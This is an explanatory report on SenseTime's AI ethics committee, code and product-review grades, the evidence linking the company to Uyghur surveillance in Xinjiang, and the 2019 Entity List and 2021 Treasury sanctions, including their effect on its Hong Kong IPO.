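# SenseTime's AI ethics claims, the Uyghur surveillance allegations and the US sanctions

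## SenseTime, its ethics committee and the surveillance of Uyghurs

SenseTime is a Hong Kong-based artificial intelligence company best known for facial recognition, software that finds a face in an image and matches it against stored ones. Since 2019 the US government has put the company or its subsidiaries on several restricted lists, at first over the alleged use of its technology in the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people in the Xinjiang region of western China. SenseTime denies the allegations. It has an AI ethics committee, a published code of ethics and a procedure for screening its own products. Critics who see a contrast between these measures and the allegations have accused it of ethics-washing, which means using ethics language or bodies to protect an organisation's reputation or avoid regulation without changing its conduct.

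### The company

Tang Xiao'ou, a professor of information engineering at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, founded SenseTime in October 2014 with the computer scientist Xu Li and others. Tang died in December 2023. SenseTime's *Corporate Governance* page shows that the company's leaders still have ties to the university. Xu, now chairman and chief executive, earned his doctorate there. Wang Xiaogang, the chief technology officer, became a professor there, and Lin Dahua, the chief scientist, is responsible for the joint laboratory of the university and the company.

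SenseTime's early business was computer vision. Several Chinese police departments have used its SenseFace and SenseTotem systems to look for suspects in video footage, and the selfie app Meitu used its software to retouch faces. In 2018 the Chinese government designated SenseTime one of its national AI "champions". The China Internet Investment Fund, a state-owned enterprise under the country's internet regulator, holds a "golden share" in the company, which is usually a small stake that gives its owner special rights over company decisions. The parent company, SenseTime Group Inc., is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 30 December 2021.

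In 2023 SenseTime launched SenseNova, a family of large generative models, and it now presents itself chiefly as a supplier of generative AI and the computing power behind it. Its revenue passed RMB 5 billion in 2025, up 33% on the year, according to SenseTime (2026). But it still sells computer vision, its older business. SenseTime's *2025 年可持續發展報告* (2026), its sustainability report for 2025, cites the market researcher IDC for a 22.8% share of China's computer-vision market, the largest for the ninth year running. The report also lists Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Dubai and Singapore as cities that run SenseFoundry, the company's vision platform for city management. Questions about what SenseTime will let a government do with its cameras are therefore still current.

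### The committee and the code

SenseTime set up its AI Ethics and Governance Committee in January 2020, three months after the first US listing. According to a press release, SenseTime (2021), the committee had two outside AI ethics academics and four senior managers as members. The release did not name them. SenseTime's *平衡发展”的人工智能治理白皮书* (2022), a Chinese-language white paper on AI governance, gave the same breakdown and named two of the managers: Zhang Wang, a vice president who chaired the committee, and Yang Fan, a co-founder who now sits on the company's board.

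The committee's outside members are harder to identify. The white paper's editorial board included Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, but the paper doesn't describe either as a committee member. Xue has been an independent director of SenseTime's listed parent company since December 2021 and has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance since 2019.

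Two main documents describe the committee's present arrangement. SenseTime's current web page, *AI Ethics and Governance*, describes the internal members as senior leaders of departments close to the subject and the external ones as experts from universities, technology companies or think tanks. Either the board of directors or at least two internal members must nominate an external member, so every external nomination comes from within the company. SenseTime's *商汤科技AI伦理与治理宣传手册* (2025), a Chinese-language ethics handbook from December, still lists Zhang as chair and sets out three tiers: the committee, which decides strategy and major questions; a secretariat, which handles daily business; and working groups, which carry out projects. It gives neither the number of members nor the names of the external ones, so the familiar figure of six members may be out of date. An organisation chart in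 SenseTime's 2025 sustainability report includes public relations among the committee's working functions, alongside ethics review, information security and standard-setting.

In June 2020, five months after creating the committee, SenseTime published its Code of Ethics for AI Sustainable Development. The company often mentions that a United Nations resource guide on AI strategies later listed the code. The code's three principles are "sustainability, human-centric, and controllable technology", which SenseTime's *Sustainability Report 2024* explains in English. Sustainability covers society, the economy, culture and the environment. Controllable technology means that people should control AI and be responsible for what it does. Under the human-centric principle, the company promises to "ensure the protection of human rights and privacy and deploy technology without prejudice".

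Taken literally, that last promise would be very hard to reconcile with police using ethnicity recognition, software that labels a face with an ethnic group such as Uyghur, to single people out. But the same principle also calls for respecting and balancing differences in history, culture and social development between countries. An older SenseTime web page, *Ethical and Responsible AI*, emphasizes respect for those differences and does not mention human rights. The published wording contains no rule for cases where a government's treatment of a minority is itself one of those differences.

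In November 2021 SenseTime followed the code with a report on "balanced development", the view that AI governance and AI development should advance together. The 2022 white paper repeats this view and compares governance to a car's steering wheel and development to its engine. It ranks AI systems on four levels, which the English announcement, SenseTime (2022), translates as functional, reliable, controllable and trustworthy. Only the top level includes conformity with human values. The white paper's eight requirements for product design are more useful to an outsider. They include respect for human rights, freedom from bias, and a rule that sensitive personal information may be handled only with the person's explicit consent or in "specific circumstances" that the law provides for. The exception is what matters for police work, because police do not ask suspects to consent to a face search.

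SenseTime (2023) extended the same principles to generative models and was meant to let society understand and supervise the company's ethics work. The 2025 handbook has seven design requirements instead of the earlier eight, including new ones for data quality and intellectual property. Respect for human rights is no longer a separate requirement. It has been replaced by the protection of "individual rights", such as a person's rights over their image, reputation, privacy and personal information. Human rights remain in the handbook under the human-centric principle, so this may be only a change of emphasis.

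### How a product passes review

According to the SenseTime white paper, every AI product must go through an ethics review when the project starts, when the product is released and while it is in operation. The handbook shows the review process in a flowchart, with one column for the business team and one for the ethics team.

The business team begins. It opens a ticket on an internal platform and fills in a self-assessment of the planned product. The ethics team then assigns one of five risk grades. The definitions date from 2022, and the 2025 sustainability report pairs each with a treatment:

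| Grade | What falls under it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| E4 | AI products contrary to SenseTime's ethical principles or to laws and regulations | Complete ban |
| E3 | Products that directly concern end-product safety, individual rights, fair markets, public safety or ecological safety | Strict review throughout |
| E2 | Products with an indirect or potentially important effect on the same things | Special assessment |
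| E1 | Products with no obvious effect on them | Mainly self-checks |
| E0 | Products without machine learning or any AI function | No ethics review |

A team whose product is graded E4 must redesign it or give it up. For grades E1 to E3, the ethics team draws up a checklist for the development stage. Before release, the business team reopens the ticket and supplies the information on that checklist. The ethics team then passes the product or sends it back for changes and a second review, and no product may be released without a pass. After the sale, the ethics team follows up on all E3 products and some E2 products, chosen at random or because they need special attention. The business team has to provide documents for this or arrange interviews with customers and users.

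On paper, then, the ethics team can block a launch. According to the white paper, the company may also reject a new proposal, halt a project under development or withdraw a product already on the market. This wording permits these actions but does not require them, and the handbook describes no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two teams. The flowchart also has no step at which the committee, let alone one of its external members, decides on a particular product. Such a case could presumably reach the committee as a "major decision", but the handbook does not define that term.

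On a plain reading, police facial recognition belongs in E3, because it bears directly on individual rights and public safety, and E3 products may be sold once they pass. To reach E4, a product has to break the law or the company's principles, and the definition doesn't specify which country's law. A system that Chinese police may lawfully buy would pass the legal test in China, so only the three principles could put it in E4. The grade also applies to the product, and none of the published criteria covers who the buyer is or the region where the buyer means to use it, although a face-search system raises very different questions in a Shanghai office lobby and at a checkpoint in Xinjiang. The white paper's only worked example of ethical design is a chess-playing robot for children, so it doesn't show how the company has graded a police system.

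SenseTime publishes its ethics review procedure, but the handbook gives no number of products reviewed, no breakdown by grade and no example of a product that the ethics team stopped. The company's goals for 2026 and 2027 include a public report on ethics review and management, which suggests that it sees the gap too. It has published other figures, such as the 34 AI ethics standards it had helped to write by the end of 2024, but these measure its activity in the field rather than what it refuses to sell.

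Almost all of this rests on the company's word. Outsiders can read the code and the white paper and look up the directors, but they cannot check who the external committee members are, whether every product enters the review, or whether an E4 grade has ever lost the company a contract. SenseTime does point to two outside checks. According to its report for 2024, a third party audited the governance system, the review platform, individual review projects and the review standards that year. The passage on the audit names no auditor and gives no findings. In January 2025, according to the handbook, the company passed a pilot certification for ethics review committees. China's science ministry and its market regulator had launched the scheme, which certifies how a company runs its committee. The certification is some evidence that a working procedure exists, but it is weak evidence on sales to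 Chinese police, because the certifying authority and the customer belong to the same state.

SenseTime dates its ethical principles to 2017 and some form of product review to 2019, but by its own chronology it set up the committee in 2020 and introduced the E0 to E4 grades in 2022. The company's joint venture in Xinjiang and the first reports about its software and Uyghurs date from 2017 to 2019, before the committee or the grades existed. Neither the white paper nor the handbook mentions Xinjiang.

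### Xinjiang and the police data platform

Xinjiang is home to Uyghurs, Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and other traditionally Muslim peoples. Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in 2016, and from 2017 the authorities greatly expanded a network of detention camps, which they called training centres. *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials Pursuant to Global Magnitsky Human Rights*, a U.S. Treasury press release from July 2020, cites press reports that the camps had held more than one million Muslims. Former detainees reported torture and deaths among fellow inmates. The release announced sanctions on Chen, three other current or former officials and the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, the regional police.

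The police ran much of the surveillance through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a computer system that pools data about the region's residents. According to the U.S. Treasury, the system created biometric records for millions of Uyghurs. Police use it to track where people go, whom they meet and what they read, and it picks out those who might be a threat. Some of them are held in the camps without charge, trial or a fixed release date. Citing press reports, the Treasury adds that the technology looks exclusively for Uyghurs based on their appearance. This claim bears on facial recognition companies, though the release does not name SenseTime or any other supplier of the platform. The release also comes from a government in open rivalry with China, and it relies on press reports for several of its most serious claims.

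In an assessment published on 31 August 2022, the United Nations human rights office found serious human rights violations in Xinjiang and concluded that the arbitrary detention of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups may amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected the assessment as disinformation. It maintains that the camps were vocational training centres meant to counter terrorism and religious extremism, and that the last trainees had left by the end of 2019.

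## The 2019 Entity List case

The US Commerce Department put SenseTime on the Entity List on 9 October 2019. Suppliers need a licence to send US-controlled goods, software or technology to anyone on the list. The department published none of its evidence about the company, so outsiders have to judge the case mainly from what reporters and SenseTime's business partners had already made public.

### The joint venture in Urumqi

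The best-documented link between SenseTime and Xinjiang is a company called Tangli. In November 2017 Leon Technology, a major supplier of surveillance and data-analysis technology in Xinjiang, announced that it would set up Tangli with SenseTime in Urumqi, the regional capital. According to a broker's note on the announcement, SenseTime would pay RMB 7.65 million for 51% through its Shenzhen subsidiary, and Leon would pay RMB 7.35 million for 49%. Tangli was to sell AI products and complete systems, at first mainly for the security market. Leon would provide sales channels, client relationships and on-site engineering, while SenseTime would provide standard and customised products and technical support before, during and after each sale.

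This is strong evidence because it comes from what a listed company told its own investors well before the US acted. The sums are small, but the terms made SenseTime the majority owner and technical supplier of a security business in Xinjiang in the year when the authorities began to expand the camps. The terms don't show what Tangli later sold. The Financial Times called it a "smart policing" company, and Hawkins (2020), in *Banned, But Not Broken*, an article in the magazine The Wire China, wrote that it provided data analysis and surveillance for police in Xinjiang. A contract naming the police customer and the software would establish much more, but the public case has not included one.

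SenseTime sold a 51% stake in April 2019, but reports differ on which company the stake was in. Fortune (2021) wrote that it was in Leon itself, which would make SenseTime the former majority owner of a leading Xinjiang surveillance firm. According to the Financial Times, as quoted in The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019), SenseTime sold its 51% of Tangli to Leon. The Financial Times version is almost certainly right, because it fits the ownership split announced in 2017.

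The Financial Times called the sale the first time a major Chinese technology company had opted out of operations in the region. SenseTime left six months before the US added it to the Entity List, which counts in its favour. But the buyer was Leon, the surveillance supplier, which said that Tangli's plans had not changed and that Tangli's researchers now had command of the main technologies. The sale ended SenseTime's ownership, but it is not evidence that any SenseTime software left Xinjiang. It is also unclear whether SenseTime continued to license software to Tangli afterwards.

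SenseTime had also left SenseNets, another joint venture, which it had formed with the video company NetPosa. According to Hawkins, SenseTime sold its 49% stake in 2018, and a spokesperson attributed the sale to "business considerations". Victor Gevers, a Dutch hacker who looks for privacy breaches, later found that SenseNets had left a database open on the internet. It held location data on more than 2.6 million people in Xinjiang and labelled each person's ethnicity; 28% were Uyghurs. This is direct evidence that a company SenseTime helped create tracked people in Xinjiang. It is weaker evidence about SenseTime's own software, because an ethnicity label can come from an identity record as easily as from facial analysis, and SenseTime had sold its stake before Gevers found the data.

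### The New York Times report

In mid-April 2019 the New York Times reporter Paul Mozur described how Chinese police used facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs. According to Hong Kong Free Press's (2019) summary of his report, the system looked exclusively for Uyghurs based on their appearance and kept records of their movements. In July 2020 the US Treasury made the same claim in almost the same words, citing press reports. The Treasury was probably relying on the same evidence, so its claim should not be treated as independent confirmation.

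Mozur had good evidence for the practice. He had spoken to five people with direct knowledge of the systems and had reviewed police databases, procurement documents and the companies' advertising. According to The China Project, police in the central city of Sanmenxia had screened whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times in one month. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018, and police in Shaanxi wanted cameras that could separate "Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes". Some departments and companies called this "minority identification", according to the article's text as reposted by Best Practice AI.

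The case against SenseTime in particular was weaker. The article named it, along with Yitu, Megvii, CloudWalk and Hikvision, as a company that had worked on the technology, but the widely repeated examples, Sanmenxia and Shaanxi, involve police customers and do not identify SenseTime as the supplier. SenseTime told the paper it had no knowledge of its technology being used to profile Uyghurs. The patent applications that the Treasury cited in 2021 are much more specific to the company, but they were not part of the public case in 2019.

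Much of the report's new information concerned police outside Xinjiang, in cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou and in Fujian province. A company with no business in Xinjiang could still sell ethnicity recognition to one of these departments.

New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of “Re-education” Technologies in Northwest China* originally said that Megvii had openly admitted that its software was in use in Xinjiang. The editors' correction, citing the journalist Kai Strittmatter, attributes the admission to SenseTime instead. This would be damaging if confirmed and is worth following up, but it is too weak to support a conclusion because the attribution has changed and the correction gives neither the date nor the wording of the admission.

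### What the rule says about SenseTime

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, made the listing in a short legal notice, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). It added 28 entities, 20 of which were official bodies: Xinjiang's regional police, 18 of its subordinate bureaus and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies, including SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua.

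The End-User Review Committee made the decision. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add an entity by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry.

The panel must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is low, since the panel does not have to find that a company broke any law or knew what its customers were doing. The bureau also did not have to invite public comment before the rule took effect.

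The bureau gave one collective reason for listing all 28 entities, which was that they had "been implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The panel found that the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US interests and that the companies were "enabling" those activities. SenseTime's entry gives only its name and an address in a Beijing science park, and the notice identifies no SenseTime product, contract or customer. The entries for Hikvision, Dahua and two other companies include Xinjiang addresses. Neither Tangli nor Leon is among the 28.

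The legal standard requires specific facts, so the panel presumably had some. They may have been classified information or the previous spring's press reports. Without knowing which, an outsider can take the listing as a sign that a majority of the panel considered SenseTime at least a serious risk, but not as independent evidence of what the company did.

The timing also drew suspicion. Elegant (2019) reported in *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist* that the announcement came days before high-level US-Chinese trade talks, though Commerce said the two were unrelated. Hawkins wrote that this was seemingly the first time the US had used the list to punish companies for human rights abuse. She quoted Matt Sheehan, a writer on US-Chinese technology ties, who said the view in China was that Washington wanted to undercut leading Chinese firms "with a gesture to human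 rights". Although a commercial motive wouldn't make the allegation false, it would be a reason to want the evidence, which Commerce has not supplied.

The listing required anyone sending SenseTime an item under US export control to get a licence. The bureau would review a few categories case by case, such as protective gear against chemical or biological agents. For everything else it adopted a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses a licence unless the applicant can show a good reason to grant one. The requirement applies whenever a listed entity is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user.

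The listing did less damage than many people expected. It did not stop Americans from investing in SenseTime or buying its products. PitchBook, a financial data firm, still listed Qualcomm, Fidelity, Silver Lake and Tiger Global as investors in May 2020. Xu Bing, a member of SenseTime's board, told Hawkins that the company had prepared for sanctions and had "a sufficient level of hardware reserve". Hawkins also cites Paul Triolo of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, who believed some companies on the Entity List were buying American chips through unofficial resellers. Companies could also get around the restrictions by buying foreign-made products, which were generally exempt if US content made up less than 25% of their value.

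### What SenseTime denied

SenseTime said it was "deeply disappointed" by the decision. According to Fortune, the company added that it was "actively developing our A.I. code of ethics" to make sure people used its technology responsibly. NBC Washington reports that SenseTime also said at the time that it had no business in Xinjiang and was unaware of any use of its technology there.

The first claim is in the present tense. It may well have been true by October 2019, since SenseTime had sold its share of Tangli in April. But it does not cover the roughly 17 months when the company majority-owned a security business in Urumqi.

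The second claim is harder to accept. Under the terms of the venture, SenseTime was to provide the products and support them after they were sold, so it should have known if Tangli sold even one such system in Xinjiang. The claim could still be true if Tangli never sold anything with SenseTime's software, or if SenseTime meant only October 2019. SenseTime could clear this up by publishing what Tangli sold.

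A month before the listing, SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, told Bloomberg News that police who used the company's technology had bought it through third parties. A supplier that sells this way may not know where its software ends up, so its ignorance is weak evidence that the software isn't in Xinjiang. It also raises the question of why the supplier didn't find out. Neither claim covers police in Hangzhou or Fujian, where the New York Times had found the same practice.

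Megvii, which was named in the same listing, said there were "no grounds" for its inclusion, according to Elegant. But it also disclosed that projects in Xinjiang had brought in around 1% of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. The reports of SenseTime's reply include no comparable figure.

By May 2020 SenseTime had broadened its denial. The company told The Wire China that its technology "has never been applied for any unethical practices" and, in Hawkins's account, insisted that the technology was not used in Xinjiang. The previous October it had said only that it was unaware of such use. The reported statements don't explain how the company became certain, and they leave SenseTime to decide what counts as "unethical".

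The US had made an allegation about past conduct, and SenseTime replied in part with a plan for future conduct, a code of ethics. It followed through with the ethics committee three months later and the code in June 2020, but neither could resolve the question of what Tangli had sold.

### MIT's review

The listing also embarrassed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Tang Xiao'ou had earned his doctorate. In February 2018, Tang helped announce there that SenseTime was joining the Quest for Intelligence, the university's AI research initiative, as a partner. Hawkins reports that the alliance paid for 27 research projects involving about 50 faculty members. MIT's disclosures to the US government show three donations in 2018, worth $8.5 million, from the MIT Hong Kong Foundation, and SenseTime made a fourth gift in 2019.

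In the week of the listing, MIT said it would review its relationship with SenseTime, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI project under review at MIT*. The review would cover every organisation newly added to the Entity List, and a spokeswoman quoted by Caixin Global said MIT would "modify any interactions, as necessary".

Seven months later MIT told Hawkins that it would not return the money. Richard Lester, an associate provost, described it as a gift for unrestricted research. He said that MIT's faculty had chosen the projects, the results would be open and publishable, and any intellectual property belonged solely to the university. Lester reasonably answered the concern that SenseTime was buying technology, but he didn't address the objection that the gift let the company benefit from MIT's reputation. MIT gave Hawkins no findings from the review, and it remains unclear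 when or how the partnership ended.

### How the listing narrowed

The 2019 entry gave only the name "Sense Time", a trade name that could refer to the whole group. On 5 June 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) narrowed the listing by replacing that entry with Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd., a subsidiary at the same address, and keeping "Sense Time" as an alias. A second Bureau of Industry and Security rule on 22 July, also titled *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020), did not change the names and only eased the licence policy for items needed against infectious disease.

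It is uncertain whether Commerce meant to narrow the entry. The bureau described the change as "adding an additional name", which sounds like widening it. The bureau made the same kind of edit to Hikvision's entry in the same rule, so it may have been routinely replacing brand names with registered ones. However, the registered name in Hikvision's entry was that of the main company, while the one in SenseTime's belonged to one of several subsidiaries.

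SenseTime relied on the difference when it filed for its initial public offering in August 2021. Bloomberg News' *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* reports that the prospectus cited advice from the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed that the restrictions applied only to Beijing SenseTime. Bloomberg noted that this was narrower than most people had understood the blacklisting to be. The remaining alias, "Sense Time", weakens the company's reading but does not rule it out. The bureau explains that it lists aliases to help exporters identify an entity, so "Sense Time" can be read as another name for the Beijing company rather than for the whole group. SenseTime's *Supplemental Prospectus* shows that its lawyers applied the same principle, that a listing binds only the entity it names, to the Treasury's action that December.

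IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, noticed the passage in the 672-page prospectus and took its findings to Axios, which published them in September 2021. Axios' *Scoop* called the result a way to "sidestep" the sanctions. A Commerce spokesperson, when asked about it, referred to "Beijing SenseTime's placement on the Entity List" and neither endorsed nor rejected the lawyers' view.

IPVM had also found signs that Beijing SenseTime was an important unit of the group. It owned 68 of the 100 patents that the prospectus listed as material to the business. The copyright notice on the group's main website named Beijing SenseTime in July 2021, but by 20 August, the day of the filing according to Axios, it named Shanghai SenseTime instead. None of this breaks the rule, but a sister company that buys American chips needs a licence to pass them on to Beijing SenseTime, because the requirement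 also applies when the listed company is the end user. The practical value of the narrowing therefore depends on how well the group can keep its units apart, which outsiders cannot see. SenseTime said it had adopted export-control measures for the entire group out of caution.

SenseTime said in its prospectus that its subsidiary's placement on the Entity List had caused no material harm, and revenue grew by 14% in 2020, the subsidiary's first full year on the list. But the company also warned that it might be unable to compete in certain business lines if the subsidiary stayed on the list for long.

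In September 2025 Commerce moved to close part of this gap with a rule that automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. In November 2025, after a trade truce with China, it suspended the rule for a year. Even in force, the rule applies only down the chain of ownership. It would cover companies that Beijing SenseTime owns, but not its publicly traded parent, SenseTime Group Inc., or sister companies that the parent holds through other subsidiaries. Commerce would have to add those companies to the list by name.

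## The 2021 Treasury designation and the delayed share sale

On 10 December 2021 the US Treasury put SenseTime Group Limited, a Hong Kong subsidiary of SenseTime, on its list of "Chinese military-industrial complex companies", known as the NS-CMIC list. US persons may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of a company on this list. Unlike the Commerce Department in 2019, the Treasury gave a reason specific to SenseTime. It acted in the middle of SenseTime's initial public offering (IPO).

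### The Treasury's reasons

The accusation concerns another subsidiary, Shenzhen SenseTime, wholly owned by SenseTime Group Limited. The U.S. Treasury wrote in *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, a press release for International Human Rights Day, that Shenzhen SenseTime had developed facial recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs". It added that, in patent applications, the company had highlighted its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks.

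The legal test was much less demanding. The executive order behind the list only required the Treasury to find that SenseTime Group Limited owned or controlled a company that operates, or has operated, in China's surveillance technology sector. A supplier of face-search systems to Chinese police would probably meet that test even if it had never mentioned Uyghurs. The designation therefore doesn't show that the Treasury proved the claim about ethnicity. None of the stated reasons concerns the military, despite the name of the list.

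On the same day, under a different order, the Treasury sanctioned two senior Xinjiang officials, Shohrat Zakir and Erken Tuniyaz, over serious human rights abuse. It made no such finding about SenseTime. The South China Morning Post's *US sanctions Chinese AI firm SenseTime, Xinjiang officials, citing human rights abuses* went further than the release, reporting that a Treasury official had identified the company as responsible for abuse.

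### The patent application

IPVM, a video surveillance publication, had found what appears to be the same patent application eleven months earlier. SenseTime filed it in July 2019, according to BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech*. The application presented facial recognition as a way to make security work more efficient. Its examples included searches for "a middle-aged Uighur with sunglasses and a beard" and for a Uyghur wearing a mask. The Treasury's release also mentions the beard, sunglasses and mask, so the Treasury was probably relying on this document. The release referred to "patent applications" in the plural but did not identify any.

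Judging by the example, the user would search by description, whereas ordinary face matching requires a picture of the person the police are looking for. A search by description can return everyone in a database who seems to fit, and ethnicity is one of the search terms.

ProPrivacy's *Huawei and other Chinese tech firms filed patents for AI tech* also quotes SenseTime's patent application as dividing people into groups such as Han, Uyghur, non-Han and non-Uyghur. BBC News attributes this wording to Megvii's application, and ProPrivacy gives nearly the same words for both companies, so it is safer not to count the wording against SenseTime.

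The application is good evidence that people at SenseTime had thought of this capability, considered it workable and wanted legal protection for it. It is harder to dismiss than a critic's allegation because SenseTime wrote it for its own purposes. But an applicant doesn't need a finished product, and the reported passages name no customer, so they don't show that SenseTime built the search, that it worked, or that any police force bought it. The Treasury's claim that Shenzhen SenseTime "has developed" such programs goes further than the application supports, and the release gives no other evidence for it. Two examples in one application are also weak evidence of a "particular focus" on Uyghurs.

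Baidu, another Chinese company whose patent application mentioned classifying people by ethnicity, told BBC News that such references are examples to explain the technology and do not represent its expected use. This is a reasonable point about patents in general, but it doesn't explain why SenseTime chose a Uyghur as its example of someone a security system might look for.

Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told BBC News that China's Ministry of Public Security requires its video surveillance networks to detect ethnicity, particularly that of Uyghurs, and that any company selling to the police has to meet this requirement. The Next Web's *Surveillance group exposes disturbing Huawei patent for AI-powered Uighur detection* (2021) adds that IPVM had found 12 government projects across China that required Uyghur analytics. Charles Rollet, a researcher at IPVM, similarly told Asher-Schapiro in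 *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs* that a facial recognition company with police customers is going to have this kind of feature. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that cameras in public places in Xinjiang did not "target any specific ethnicity". If Wang and Rollet are right about what the police demand, SenseTime is more likely to have built what it described, but this inference from the market doesn't identify any sale by the company.

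SenseTime did not dispute the wording. In January 2021 a spokeswoman told BBC News that the references were "regrettable" and that the patent predated the company's code of ethics, which it had begun to develop in mid-2019. In its reply to IPVM, as quoted by ProPrivacy, SenseTime said the technology was "neither designed nor intended in any way to discriminate" and that Uyghurs were only an example of the attributes its algorithm could recognise. According to The Next Web, the company promised to "update" the patent at the next opportunity, but it is unclear whether it did. Megvii said it would withdraw its own application.

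The defence about timing is correct but weak. The application did come before the code, but by its own account SenseTime was starting work on the code at about the time it filed the application. The filing, in July 2019, also came three months after the New York Times named SenseTime in its report on ethnicity recognition. By then the company almost certainly knew what a security search for "a middle-aged Uighur" would suggest.

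### What the designation restricts

The NS-CMIC list restricts Americans' dealings in a company's shares and other traded securities, including derivatives of those securities and products designed to give investors exposure to them, but does not restrict the company's business. The Entity List, by contrast, limits what Beijing SenseTime can obtain from American suppliers.

It also freezes no assets. The "NS" in the abbreviation stands for "Non-SDN". SDNs, or Specially Designated Nationals, are people and organisations whose US property the Treasury blocks and with whom Americans generally may not deal. The Treasury designated Zakir and Tuniyaz as SDNs, but not SenseTime.

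The Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), published the formal entry later that month. OFAC (2021) gives 10 December 2021 as the listing date, 8 February 2022 as the date the ban took effect, and 10 December 2022 as the last date for US holders to divest. The rule therefore still allowed Americans to buy any SenseTime security in December 2021, and the designation did not legally prevent the IPO from going ahead on time.

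### The share sale

The IPO had shrunk before the Treasury acted, so the designation cannot have caused that cut. The South China Morning Post described the offering as "already halved". The cover of SenseTime's 7 December prospectus, *Global Offering*, lists 1.5 billion shares at no more than HK$3.99 each, or about $768 million in total. *SenseTime to Delay Hong Kong IPO After US Blacklists Chinese AI Giant* (Lai, 2021) reported that trading was due to begin on 17 December.

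The designation came on Friday 10 December, the day SenseTime was due to price the shares, Fortune reported. The next day, in its *Company Statement*, SenseTime called the accusations "unfounded" and a "fundamental misperception of our Company", and regretted being caught up in geopolitical tension. It said that it had complied with applicable laws in all material respects, and that its "AI Ethics Council", apparently the committee under another name, ensured that the business kept to ethical principles.

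SenseTime did not mention Uyghurs, Shenzhen SenseTime or the patent applications in the statement. In January it had called the references to Uyghurs regrettable, which concedes that they existed, so "unfounded" cannot be right about that part of the Treasury's case. It could be right about the claim that the company had developed the software, and saying so would have been a much stronger reply.

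SenseTime had been more specific in its prospectus, where it disclosed sales to customers in Xinjiang and said they complied with Chinese law, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions*. Over the four years covered, these sales peaked at 0.6% of revenue in 2019, and there were none in the first half of 2021.

These small figures matter because of the company's earlier statements. In October 2019 SenseTime said it had no business in Xinjiang, which could still be true if all of that year's sales came earlier, for instance through Tangli, its former joint venture in Urumqi. Its May 2020 statement that its technology was not used in Xinjiang is harder to reconcile with the prospectus, because customers there had bought from SenseTime as recently as 2019 and all of them would have had to stop using what they bought. The percentages don't show who the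 customers were or what they bought, so they are not evidence of sales to the police.

On Monday 13 December SenseTime postponed the IPO, saying it wanted to give investors time to consider the designation, and promised to refund all applicants. According to the South China Morning Post's *SenseTime postpones US$768 million IPO in Hong Kong*, some earlier investors had the right to make SenseTime buy back their shares if it did not list by a set date, which gave the company a reason not to wait long.

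SenseTime relaunched the offering on 20 December, at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 a share, with two important changes. First, it excluded US investors. Until then, large American institutions could have bought shares under an exemption from US registration rules. The company's lawyers advised that they still legally could, but SenseTime kept them out because of the "dynamic and evolving nature" of US regulations.

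SenseTime also changed its cornerstone investors, who commit before an IPO to buy a set amount. It ended some earlier agreements, amended others and signed new ones. Nine investors now committed $511.6 million, enough for about two-thirds of the shares on offer. The largest commitment, $200 million, came from the Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund, a national fund that China's State Council had approved. An investment company of Shanghai's Xuhui district added $150 million, and a company owned by the Shanghai city government $72.5 million. These three, a Shanghai AI fund and a state-owned tourism group from the city of Taizhou were all state-backed, and they accounted for about 85% of the cornerstone money. The other four investors included a Hong Kong eye-care company and an overseas arm of the carmaker SAIC.

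Trading began on 30 December, 13 days later than planned. SenseTime raised $740 million in Hong Kong's fifth-largest IPO that year, according to The Standard's *SenseTime shares up 150pc since late December IPO*. The shares sold at the bottom of the price range, but selling the same number at the top would have raised only about $28 million more. By early January the share price had risen 150%.

The designation delayed SenseTime's IPO by less than two weeks, and the company chose to turn away American buyers in response. The IPO still went ahead, but with heavy support from Chinese state investors, and it is hard to know how it would have fared without them.

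### Why American investors could still buy the shares

The Treasury named SenseTime Group Limited, an unlisted subsidiary, but not its parent, SenseTime Group Inc., whose shares trade in Hong Kong.

SenseTime's lawyers at Hughes Hubbard & Reed, who had read the Entity List just as narrowly, based their advice on this difference. They relied on OFAC's published guidance that a designation covers only the listed legal entity, not its parent or subsidiaries. The ban also covered securities that derive from a listed company's securities or give exposure to them. The lawyers argued that the parent's shares could not derive from SenseTime Group Limited's securities because it had none that were publicly traded. On this reading, the designation prohibited almost nothing, and Americans could keep their shares and buy more.

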